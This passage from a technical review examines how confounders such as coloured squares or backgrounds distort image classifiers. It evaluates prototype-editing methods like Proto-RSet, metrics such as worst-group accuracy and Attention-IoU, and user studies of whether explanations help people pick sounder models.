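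The participants could work quickly because the squares were so conspicuous. Looking at all 1,509 prototypes in 31.5 minutes leaves about 1.3 seconds for each. A less obvious confounder, such as a type of vegetation that grows only where one species lives, would take longer to judge. At ten seconds per prototype, reviewing them all would take more than four hours, and computing time would hardly matter. Moffett and colleagues say these networks are hard to comprehend partly because they have so many prototypes. A tool that directed users to the most suspicious prototypes might therefore save more time than a faster edit.

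### Did the edits remove the confounder?

Donnelly and colleagues looked for confounded prototypes that remained after editing with feedback from one participant, chosen at random from those who had found all 27 clear cases. This time they counted a prototype as confounded if a coloured square covered most of the patch shown to the user. Confounded prototypes made up 0.5% of those in the Proto-RSet model and 6.3% of those in the ProtoPDebug model.

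The percentages make the difference look larger than it is. They correspond to 7 confounded prototypes for Proto-RSet and 21 for ProtoPDebug, which implies that the Proto-RSet model still had about 1,400 prototypes and the ProtoPDebug model only about 330. Proto-RSet therefore left a third as many confounded prototypes, although its percentage was a twelfth of ProtoPDebug's. The participant had not marked any of Proto-RSet's seven, and marking them would have removed them. ProtoPDebug does not guarantee that marking a prototype removes it. The comparison is between only two models and is based on one successful participant's choices.

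Counting prototypes also misses any reliance on the squares that is not visible in them. Each prototype belongs to one species, so for at least 73 of the 100 species with squares, the participants had none of the 27 clearly confounded prototypes to remove. The network may have hardly used the squares for these species, or it may have used them through prototypes that looked acceptable. The features of one grid cell depend on a larger part of the image than the patch shown to the user, so a prototype displayed as a wing can respond partly to a square beside the wing.

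Accuracy on clean validation images doesn't show whether editing has removed a confounder, because a confounded prototype does little harm when no square is present. Suppose the auklet class gives a weight of 5 to an orange-square prototype, whose similarity is 0.9 for images with an orange square and 0.1 for those without. A photograph of a puffin scores 6 for "puffin" and 3 from the other auklet prototypes. Without a square, its total auklet score is 3.5, so the model classifies it correctly, but adding a square raises that score to 7.5 and the model labels it an auklet.

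| Photograph of a puffin | Auklet score before removal | Auklet score after removal | Puffin score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No square | 3.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Orange square | 7.5 | 3 | 6 |

For simplicity, this example keeps the other weights the same. The model classifies the clean photograph correctly before and after the edit, so only the photograph with the misleading square shows that the edit fixed something. The study had no such photographs.

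Average accuracy on clean images fell by half a point after the edit. The standard error across participants was only about 0.13 points, so this loss is unlikely to be chance variation between them. Accuracy could have improved, because before the edit an auklet without its orange square loses 4 points of its usual score and may be mistaken for another species. If the edit shifts weight to prototypes of the auklet's bill or head, the model should recognise more auklets in clean photographs.

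One likely reason is that the participants removed many sound prototypes. They removed about 81 on average, but only 27 were clearly confounded, so at least 54 removals were less clear cases or mistakes. The exclusion rule screened out people who removed prototypes from images without a square, but it set no limit on removing sound prototypes from images that had one. The result for plain deletion also supports this explanation. Deleting prototypes that respond only to squares should barely affect clean images, yet plain deletion lowered performance on them by 6.4 points, which suggests that many of the deleted prototypes had helped to recognise birds.

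Proto-RSet recovered almost all of that loss by adjusting the other weights. This is useful because real users will make mistakes too, but the penalised refit recovered the loss just as well.

The unchanged backbone may be another reason. It learned its features from images in which a coloured square was often enough to identify the species, so it may have learned less about those birds than it would have from clean images. Changing the last layer's weights can't add features the backbone didn't learn. The study reports only changes relative to the confounded model and doesn't include a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs, so it is unclear how much the squares had reduced accuracy.

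### The skin-lesion classifier

The third experiment used a confounder already present in its dataset, HAM10000, which contains images of skin lesions in seven diagnostic categories, some benign and some malignant. Donnelly and colleagues trained a ProtoPNet with a ResNet-34 backbone on it and got a model with only 21 distinct prototypes. They judged that ten should be removed because they either showed something other than the lesion or duplicated another prototype.

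Proto-RSet removed nine of the ten prototypes but rejected the removal of the last, which appeared to be confounded. The edited model had 12 prototypes and a test accuracy of 71.0%, up from 70.4% before. To check the rejection, the researchers deleted the last prototype from the reference model by hand, computed a new ellipsoid and repeated the other nine removals. Accuracy fell to 57.9%.

They took this as evidence that Proto-RSet can detect when a requested change strongly conflicts with the data. But when they added 25 candidate prototypes, they could remove all ten unwanted prototypes and nine of the candidates, and the resulting model had the same test accuracy as the original. This suggests that the prototype they could not remove earlier had been essential only because the model lacked good substitutes for it.

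The small number of prototypes may explain the refusal. There are 21 prototypes for seven categories, an average of three each, and each prototype counts only towards its own category. After nine removals, some categories may have had only one or two left. A bird species with 14 prototypes is much less likely to run out of substitutes.

| Skin-lesion model | Number of prototypes | Test accuracy |
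|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 21 | 70.4% |
| Nine removals | 12 | 71.0% |
| Ten removals, overriding the refusal | 11 | 57.9% |
| 25 prototypes added, 19 removed | 27 | 70.4% |

The warning was still useful because it correctly indicated that removing the prototype would considerably hurt performance with the current selection. A practitioner who gets such a warning should add candidate prototypes before concluding that the model needs the suspicious one. This makes the model larger, and the version without any of the unwanted prototypes has more than twice as many prototypes as the version that kept a suspicious one.

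The gain of 0.6 percentage points is too small to count as evidence of better reasoning. The collection has 11,720 images, so even if a fifth of them were in the test set, the model would classify only about 14 more images correctly. Roughly two thirds of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles, so overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well the model recognises the rarer malignant lesions.

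No dermatologist chose the prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues present this as an advantage because the method worked "even under non-expert refinement". But a dermatologist might have chosen differently, for instance because the skin around a lesion can carry diagnostic information. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, so the test could not show whether the edited model had stopped using a confounder such as a ruler or a type of lighting.

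### Follow-up work

No other research group appears to have published a replication of these experiments. Donnelly's dissertation, *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery* (2026), includes the method as one of three main contributions. Its abstract describes how users can correct confounded reasoning while accuracy stays the same, but doesn't mention a new experiment.

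A single prototype can mix several visual features, such as a bird's head and its wings, or a gull and the water around it, a problem that Proto-RSet does not solve. Removing the gull-and-water prototype also discards the valid evidence from the gull, while keeping it preserves the confounder. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) introduced YoursProtoP, a method that lets a user split such a prototype in two.

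The user sorts some of the image patches that activate the prototype into two groups. YoursProtoP then copies the prototype, including its last-layer weights, and trains the original to respond to one group and the copy to the other, while the rest of the network stays fixed. A short round of training then adjusts the last-layer weights of both prototypes. Before any of this, the method flags prototypes whose patches form clearly separate clusters, so that users don't have to check hundreds of them.

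Michalski and colleagues tested YoursProtoP on artificial birds with known parts and on photographs of birds, cars and pets, and found that it made prototypes more consistent without reducing accuracy. They did not set out to remove confounders. A practitioner could in principle split a mixed prototype with YoursProtoP and then remove the unsound half with Proto-RSet. However, the two methods use different kinds of prototype network, and neither group tested the combination.

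*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describes two ways that removing an unwanted concept from a concept bottleneck model can fail. The remaining concepts may partly encode the same information, or the model may have relied on the concept so heavily that it performs badly without it. The drop to 57.9% on skin lesions is an example of the second failure. Donnelly and colleagues could not have detected the first in their experiments, because a prototype that partly encodes a coloured square may look sound.

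### A test that would settle the matter

A fairly small addition to the user study would show whether the edits worked. A researcher could add squares to the clean validation images in the colour associated with a different species, such as the auklet's orange square on photographs of puffins. If an edited model no longer relies on the squares, these should reduce its accuracy little more than grey squares of the same size do. The grey squares are needed as a control because any square can hide part of the bird.

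Suppose that squares in orange and other misleading colours lower the unedited model's accuracy by 20 points more than grey squares do. If editing reduces that gap to 2 points, the last layer was the right place for the repair. If the gap is still 15 points, the model still relies on colour through prototypes that look sound, and editing has mostly made it appear better. Running the same test on a strict refit, on ProtoPDebug and on a ProtoPNet trained without squares would show how much of the result is due to the ellipsoid rather than something any method could have achieved.

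A second test should use a less conspicuous confounder that participants haven't been told about. Waterbirds is an obvious candidate, with worst-group accuracy as the measure. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) lists results in which LfF, a training method that needs no background labels, raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 79.1% but average accuracy only from 90.7% to 91.9%. It would be hard to tell from the accuracy figures that Donnelly and colleagues report whether Proto-RSet had made a similar improvement.

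## How is the quality of a model's reasoning measured?

The most direct way to test whether a classifier relies on a confounder is to change the confounder and see whether the predictions change. This requires knowing what the confounder is and having images with and without it. Other measures, which examine a model's attribution maps, prototypes or concepts, often require less knowledge of the confounder, but a good score on them is weaker evidence that the model would do well on images without the confounder.

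### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any combination of label and confounder, separates the two classifiers that tied at 90% overall accuracy in the earlier example. But measuring it requires a confounder label for every test image and enough images in the rarest group. If a group has 14 images and the model's true accuracy on it is 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 14), or about 11 percentage points, so a five-point difference between two models means little. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows the problem on the Follicles dataset. Models with similar group accuracy on validation images differed noticeably on test images, even though the confounder labels were correct. Choosing by validation score still picked the model that did best on the test set.

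A high score can also depend on which images make up the worst group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the minority group of Waterbirds, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably. One method, PDE, scored slightly higher than the paper's own method on the original data but lost about 35% when the minority group changed.

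A low score can have causes other than the confounder. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes three reasons why a model might fail on landbirds over water. The model might use the whole background, use a single object in it such as a boat, or look only at the bird but struggle because most birds in that group are in flight and therefore appear smaller.

### Changing the confounder in the same image

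A swap test rules out the last explanation because it shows the model the same bird twice, on different backgrounds. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure the effect as

Δ = z(x) − z(x′),

where x is the original image, x′ is the same image without the confounder, and z is the score of the class that the model predicted for x. On Waterbirds they keep the bird fixed and remove or replace the background. They discard pairs in which the removal failed, changed other content or left conspicuous traces.

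They also discard pairs in which Δ is below a threshold, because they want to trace the confounder's influence through the network. A practitioner who wants to know how much a model relies on the confounder has to keep those pairs. Otherwise a model that uses the background in 5 images out of 100 could look as bad as one that uses it in all 100.

Class scores are also hard to compare between models, because doubling all of a model's scores doubles Δ without changing any predictions. The share of images whose predicted class changes with the background is easier to compare. If 100 birds each appear on both backgrounds, the background classifier's prediction changes for all 100 birds and the bird classifier's for none. But a classifier that labels every image "waterbird" also has a share of zero, so the share is informative only for models that are also accurate.

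The result also depends on what replaces the rest of the image. *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) takes the part of an image that supposedly explains a prediction, pastes it onto 100 other backgrounds, and counts how often the prediction holds. The networks had almost no preference for any class on plain colours, so the pasted part could easily decide the outcome. Ordinary photographs were a more demanding test, and the prediction held less often on them, only about 20% of the time for the paper's own type of network at a confidence threshold of 0.9.

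A related test lets the model use only one part of the image. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) ran this test on 1,000 Waterbirds test images.

| Part of the image used | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 84.7% | 70.5% |
| Bird only | 84.1% | 78.1% |
| Background only | 61.3% | 30.3% |

Ignoring the background lowered this model's average accuracy by 0.6 points but raised its accuracy on the worst group by 7.6 points. The background had been causing errors on the unusual images.

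Researchers can also remove the sound evidence and leave the rest of the image. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) describes a network that predicted the brightness of a small brain region, the left pallidum. The network explained 74% of the variance when given the full scan and none when the researchers masked that region. It therefore needed the region, but it would also have failed if it had needed a confounder elsewhere as well, so the test works best together with a swap.

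### Attribution maps and object masks

When nobody can edit the confounder, a practitioner can check whether a model's attribution maps fall on the object. This requires a mask, an outline of the object that a person has drawn or checked. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) uses two common scores. The pointing game counts how often the highest point of the map lies inside the mask. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of all attribution inside the mask.

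That share tends to be higher for large objects, even if the map is random. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, correct for this by dividing it by the share of the image that the mask covers. They call the result enrichment, and it equals 1 for a uniform map. Serianni and colleagues' score, Attention-IoU, compares the shapes of map and mask. If p and q are the values of the map and the mask in each cell, both scaled to add up to 1, the score is

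Σ pᵢqᵢ / Σ ((pᵢ + qᵢ)/2)².

It is 1 if the two are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

Suppose an image has 100 equal cells and the bird covers 20 of them. The table compares five maps.

| Where the attribution lies | Share inside the bird | Enrichment | Attention-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly on the bird | 1.0 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 60% on the bird, 40% on the background | 0.6 | 3 | 0.92 |
| Only on the head (5 cells) | 1.0 | 5 | 0.57 |
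| Evenly on the whole image | 0.2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Only on the background | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The head is good evidence for a species, but Attention-IoU ranks the model that uses only the head below one with 40% of its attribution on the background. A practitioner who chose by this score could pick the worse model. The other two scores don't have this problem, although they count attribution on the head the same as attribution on the rest of the bird.

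None of the scores can detect a confounder that lies on the object. If every gull in the training photographs wore an orange leg ring, a classifier could rely on the ring alone. All its attribution would fall inside the bird's mask, so its share would be 1 and its enrichment 5, the same as for the classifier that relies on the head. Recolouring the ring would expose the difference. Serianni and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which arises because a map shows which regions a model relies on but not whether it responds to shape, colour or texture there.

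All of these scores also assume that the map describes the model correctly. Researchers often test this with deletion, in which they blank out pixels in order of attribution and record how quickly the probability of the predicted class falls. Insertion instead restores the pixels to an empty image in the same order. A good result on either test means that the map is faithful to the model, even if the model's reasoning is bad. For example, a map that correctly shows a model relying on water should do well on both.

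Akter and colleagues show how far these properties can diverge. They compared ordinary training of a brain tumour classifier with a method that encourages attribution maps to stay consistent when an image is changed, for instance by flipping it.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Highest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of attribution inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
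| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The maps moved towards the tumour, but results improved on one test of faithfulness and got worse on the other. Both networks were over 94% accurate for pituitary tumours, even though the highest point of the map was inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier research had found that the type of tumour in these scans can be predicted from other parts of the image, so the networks may well have used those parts.

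Another check is to add a feature that the model can't have learned. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) trains a model on images without a bright corner pixel, then adds one to every test image of one class. If an explanation method presents this pixel as a reason for the class, the method is at fault rather than the model.

### Scores for prototypes

Most of the original ProtoPNet's prototypes did not consistently match the same part of a bird in tests, even though they have pictures that appear to make attribution maps unnecessary. Chen and colleagues wrote that the patches most similar to a prototype generally all show the same thing, such as the head of a black-footed albatross. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, using bird photographs with 15 labelled body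 parts. For every test image of the prototype's species, they drew a box of 72 by 72 pixels around the spot most similar to the prototype and noted which parts were inside. A prototype is consistent if the same part is in the box in at least 80% of the images. The consistency score is the share of consistent prototypes, which was 15% to 32% for the original ProtoPNet, depending on the backbone.

The stability score is the share of images in which the box still contains the same parts after the researchers add slight noise. The same networks scored 54% to 60%.

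A confounded prototype can score high on both consistency and stability. The box covers about a tenth of a 224-by-224-pixel image. If a prototype responds to the water around a gull's legs, the box will usually contain a leg, so the prototype may count as consistent. Stability is even easier to achieve. If a prototype responds to empty sky before and after the noise, the list of parts is empty both times, which counts as a match.

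Michalski and colleagues use a similar measure called purity. They take the ten patches that activate a prototype most and compute 1/k, where k is the number of different combinations of bird parts in those patches. If a wing is the only bird part in all ten patches, purity is 1 even when every wing has water behind it, so purity doesn't measure whether the prototype responds to the wing or the water.

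Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, measure background overlap, the share of a prototype's most relevant 5% of pixels that lies outside the object's mask. On bird photographs, the newer PIPNet had more background overlap than ProtoPNet but was also more accurate (74.0% compared with 70.2%). Ranking the two by test accuracy would therefore favour the model whose prototypes highlight more of the background.

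Schlinge and colleagues also tested the automatic pruning that Chen and colleagues proposed for background prototypes. It removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes and lowered accuracy by about one point, but the remaining prototypes scored almost the same, so Schlinge and colleagues concluded that it had not effectively removed the background ones. They split another dataset, NICO, so that backgrounds differed between training and test, but its images have no object masks, so the study can't show whether less background overlap helps when backgrounds change.

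### When the picture does not show what drives the similarity

Consistency, purity and background overlap all depend on where a prototype seems to respond. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that this location can be misleading. They started with photographs that a ProtoPNet classified correctly and in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. After they added noise too faint for people to see, the same prototype matched the bird's stomach with an even higher similarity, and the classifications stayed correct.

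Their second experiment is more relevant to confounders. They compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen bird species as low-quality JPEG files and left the images of the other 100 species unchanged. The barely visible traces of compression then correlated with the species labels, much like the coloured squares in Donnelly and colleagues' user study. When they tested the network on uncompressed photographs of the species whose training images had been compressed, similarities to the prototypes dropped sharply and accuracy fell. But the prototype pictures showed ordinary parts of birds, so a user of Proto-RSet would have had no obvious prototype to remove.

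Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, identify a reason for such failures, which they call spatial misalignment: each grid cell depends on more of the photograph than the box that users see. To measure it, they change only pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that lower the prototype's similarity most. The activation change is

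(similarity before − similarity after) / similarity before.

If the similarity falls from 6.0 to 1.5, the activation change is 0.75, which means that three quarters of the similarity could be lost without any change to the patch in the picture. The other measures are how far the box moves, how many prototypes of other classes overtake the original one, and how much accuracy falls. Of the four designs tested, ProtoPNet did worst on every measure except the movement of the box.

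The researchers used the most harmful changes they could find, so the score measures how much the surroundings can affect a prototype rather than how much they usually do. A practitioner could get a more realistic figure by replacing the background with another real one and recording the same ratio. Sacha and colleagues reduced the misalignment by training networks to respond similarly with and without the surroundings, though this training took about 40% longer. *ProtoQuant* (2026), a prototype method, still includes activation change and rank change among its tests.

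Wang and Lu trace how information moves away from its original location. They run a network on an image with the confounder and on one without it. At a chosen layer, they replace the features at the confounder's location with those from the second run, and measure how much of the confounder's effect disappears. If a class scores 8 with the confounder and 3 without it, a replacement that lowers the score to 4 removes (8 − 4)/(8 − 3), or 80%, of the effect. They found that the confounder's traces first spread to other locations, and that in later layers the replacement stops working. Prototypes sit near the end of the network, where the traces may already have spread.

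A prototype may point to the right part of an image but still mislead users about which features the model responds to there. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) scores how much several visual characteristics contribute to a prototype's similarity, and gives an example where hue matters more than shape. A prototype with a picture of a brown wing might therefore respond to brown soil. The displayed prototypes may also explain only part of a prediction. *Tell me why* (2025) recommends reporting what fraction of the prediction comes from them. If five bird prototypes contribute only half of the score, a user can't rule out that the rest comes from the background.

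### Scores for concepts

For a concept bottleneck model, the simplest measure is concept accuracy, the share of concept labels that the model predicts correctly. Measuring it requires images with concept labels, and a useless predictor can still score high. If only 5% of birds have webbed feet, a model that always predicts "no" for that concept is right 95% of the time.

Importance scores measure how much each concept affects the final class. One way to compute them is to delete a concept and record how much the model's confidence falls. *Beyond Patches* (2025) notes that earlier work typically deleted only the most important concept. Deleting a single concept can understate its importance when another concept carries the same information. If "webbed feet" and "swimming" are both present, deleting either one may barely lower the model's confidence.

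*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) finds the concepts behind a network's predictions and judges whether they are relevant to the class. Most of the explanations relied mainly on relevant concepts, but a significant proportion mixed relevant and irrelevant ones. VGG, an older network, had the least plausible explanations. Listing the concepts can draw attention to a confounder that nobody suspected, but only if it is one of the named concepts.

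Concept accuracy and importance both miss leakage, where a concept's value carries information beyond what its name describes. Suppose a model predicts 4 for webbed feet when a gull is over water and 2 when it is over land. Both values are positive, which means "present", so concept accuracy is perfect. But if the "waterbird" score is just the webbed-feet value and "landbird" scores 3, the model misclassifies every gull on land. An importance score would still correctly show that the decision depends on webbed feet.

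To detect leakage, a practitioner can take images with identical concept labels and try to predict the background from the model's concept values. In this example the prediction always succeeds. If half of the images show water, the values contain log 2 (about 0.69) units of information about the background beyond what the labels contain. With no leakage, the figure would be 0. This test shows only that the information is available to the last layer, and a swap test is needed to find out whether the last layer uses it. A practitioner can also round each concept value to "yes" or "no". If accuracy falls, the last layer was using more than the named concepts, although some of the loss may come from discarding legitimate uncertainty, as when grass half hides a foot.

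*Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* reports results that fit this pattern. On a dataset where snow or jungle backgrounds were correlated with the label, ordinary concept bottleneck models had lower worst-group accuracy than a standard network. The paper suggests that their concept values, which describe the image as a whole, preserved information about the background.

### Measures of difference between models

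Researchers who generate alternative models usually report how much these differ, for example in their predictions or, as Feng and colleagues do, in their predicted concepts. Kernel alignment compares the models' internal features instead. For each model, a researcher makes a table K of how similar its features are for every pair of images, centres both tables, and computes

Σ K₁K₂ / √(Σ K₁² · Σ K₂²),

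where the sums run over all entries. The result is 1 if the two models consider the same images similar. For concept bottleneck models, one can also compare importance scores. Re Depaolini and Hasson compared attribution maps between network designs by first averaging ten maps per design, which reduces the noise from individual training runs.

All these measures give the same number whichever model comes first, so if model A relies on stripes and model B on jungle, they can't show which to prefer. Low diversity isn't a reliable sign of quality either, because models that share a confounder would also agree. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) found that models trained with explanations as well as labels agreed closely with one another, and took this as a sign that they used the same reasons. The paper's better evidence is that its models were the most accurate on clean test images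 when the training set contained added confounders.

### Do better explanation scores predict better accuracy?

Serianni and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which between 50% and 100% of the birds had their usual background, with 20 networks at each level. As that percentage rose, worst-group accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.21 and Attention-IoU with the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Attention-IoU clearly moves in the right direction, but it fell by 42% while accuracy fell by 74%, which contradicts their claim that the two change in proportion. They also compared networks trained on very different data, whereas a practitioner has the harder task of choosing among similar models trained on the same data.

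Chapagai and colleagues tested the maps under a real change of setting. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions. They asked whether enrichment in the chest area could separate correct findings from false alarms. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen correct finding scores higher than a randomly chosen false alarm, so 0.5 is chance. The margin is how far the network's score exceeds its threshold for reporting a finding. The figures are for DenseNet-121, the convolutional network.

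| Test site | Enrichment | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 |

Enrichment was useful only in Hanoi, and even there it was less useful than the network's own confidence. Adding it to an error detector built at the original hospital never helped noticeably, and it made the detector worse in Hanoi. Concentrated maps were slightly more common with errors at the original hospital, but were more common with correct findings in Hanoi. Chapagai and colleagues think monitoring should rely on confidence rather than attribution maps.

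This is strong evidence against using such maps to catch individual errors, but weaker evidence against using them to choose between models. The mask covered the whole chest, and fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's findings had maps less concentrated in that area than a uniform map would be. Comparing maps with this mask would not have revealed reliance on a confounder within the chest, such as a drainage tube.

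In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) used expert masks to steer networks towards the right features during training. The networks did better on data from a different distribution, but the improvement did not correspond strongly to how far their attribution had moved towards the masks.

Two newer studies also found that training with masks helps. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026), replacing automatic guide maps with human ones raised accuracy on an unfamiliar photo collection from 46.6% to 56.8%. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) reports 96.6% on photographs from a new source, compared with 91.9% for the best competing method. These results are compatible with those of Viviano and colleagues, because good masks can improve training even if the resulting maps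 poorly predict which model will do best.

Scores that summarise explanations can also miss large differences in performance. In *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026), the sensitivity of a classifier for diabetic eye disease varied by 23% between demographic groups, while the consistency of its attribution maps varied by only 0.03. The study computed consistency only for correctly classified images, so the score excluded the errors that caused the difference in sensitivity.

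The evidence for prototypes concerns ordinary test accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that more accurate prototype networks generally had higher consistency and stability scores. But when *OPAL* (2026) removed two components from a prototype network, both scores fell markedly while accuracy hardly changed. Neither result shows whether a network with better scores would do better on images without a confounder.

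### When the confounder is unknown

Worst-group accuracy and swap tests require someone to name the confounder. According to *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), even some training methods that don't use group labels need them afterwards to choose among models. Relying on a tool to discover the confounder automatically is risky. In the reproducibility study, the tool SpRAy assigned images to groups inaccurately on one dataset, possibly because it had found a different confounder from the one under study.

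Some other tests work without a name, but what they can find depends on where the confounder is.

| Test | Beside the object | On the object | Spread over the whole image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the model only the object | yes | no | no |
| Share of attribution inside the object | often | no | no |
| Images from a new source | if the link is broken there | if the link is broken there | if the link is broken there |

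The first test needs only object masks. It would reveal reliance on water, vegetation or a coloured square beside the bird, but not on a leg ring or traces of compression. To detect those, a practitioner needs images from another camera, hospital or region, and has to hope that the confounder is not also correlated with the label there.

A model can also detect fewer cases in images from a new source because its threshold no longer suits them. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network detected 42.4% of oedema cases at the original hospital but only 0.8% at Stanford. It still ranked patients with and without oedema well, so much of the drop came from the threshold, which can be adjusted without changing the model. Before blaming a confounder, a practitioner should check whether the ranking has also become worse.

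## Can people pick the sounder model by looking at its explanations?

People can sometimes recognise the sounder model from its explanations, mainly when they already suspect the confounder or when the models differ greatly in quality. In the Proto-RSet user study, for example, participants knew to look for coloured squares. Experiments without such a hint have had weaker results. Labelling a few images on which the models disagree is often a more reliable way to choose.

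### Confounders that nobody has pointed out

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanations on classifiers whose reasoning they knew. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the added feature, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model confounded if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the feature's class, and normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

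They then compared attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the added feature, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical maps. On hand X-rays, the confounded models' maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the tag but only 0.13 to 0.21 for the blurred background. Maps from normal models, which did not rely on the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 on images with a tag. A practitioner who rejected every model whose map highlighted the tag could therefore reject sound ones.

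In a separate user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible confounders but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Confounded model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Confounded model, informed |
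|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that uninformed participants did not clearly reject the confounded model with any of the methods. Informed participants rejected it only with TCAV. This method measures how sensitive a class is to concepts that someone has chosen in advance, so it can flag a confounder only if it is one of those concepts.

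The same ratings look more encouraging for a user choosing between two models, who only has to rank them. With attribution maps or TCAV, the normal model's median rating was one point higher than the confounded model's, even among uninformed participants. This gap between medians does not show how often one person would choose correctly, but it suggests that comparing models is easier than judging one alone.

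*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may help detect confounders nobody suspects. Its evidence is a score for explanation methods, which does not show that a person would notice the difference.

AI agents can also inspect explanations. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), an agent sees the five chest X-rays that most strongly activate one internal feature. It rates the feature from 0 (clear evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly spurious). The agent is told that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data also has a chest drain, so, like Adebayo and colleagues' informed participants, it knows in advance which spurious cue to look for.

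### Prototypes and misplaced trust

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people can judge predictions using prototype explanations, which show the image patches a model treats as similar. This was part of 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a bird photograph, a prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, a prototype model, they believed 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the wrong ones. With Grad-CAM attribution maps, they believed 67.2% of the wrong ones.

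In a harder task, participants saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so that participants could not rely on what they knew about birds. On photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, participants chose the right class 54.5% of the time. Guessing would have given 25%, so the explanations contained useful information, but not enough for participants to choose reliably.

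Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching part of the photograph. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's similarity scores. A user may therefore approve of a prototype because of a resemblance that has little effect on the model's calculation.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the design of these studies because people differ in how they rate vague qualities such as similarity, and because the interface hid the similarity scores that the model uses. Showing the scores might have helped participants follow the calculation, but Kim and colleagues simplified the explanations because pilot studies had shown that the full versions were too complex. A real user of ProtoPNet would face that complexity.

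### Choosing between models directly

An early experiment on text gave a much better result. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), people with basic knowledge of religion compared two classifiers of online discussion posts. For one classifier, the researchers had removed many words from the training data that would not be useful elsewhere. Participants saw which words had influenced each classifier and were good at identifying the one that would work better on new text, although the other had higher test accuracy. This task is easier with text than with images because people can tell from a highlighted word what the evidence is.

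Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, ran a similar test with images. They showed 60 people five images on which three networks made identical predictions, and asked them to pick the most accurate network from the explanations alone. The networks were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5% accurate. After a first attempt, some participants spent 15 minutes rereading the explanations, while others discussed them with a chatbot trained for this purpose. Everyone then chose again.

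| Explanation method | Correct at first | After rereading | After talking to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 84% | 92% |
| SHAP | 47% | 48% | 80% |
| LIME | 36% | 32% | 52% |
| Integrated gradients | 21% | 24% | 44% |

Guessing would give 33%. Each figure in the last two columns comes from only five people, so small differences mean little, but the gap between explanation methods is large. Rereading hardly helped.

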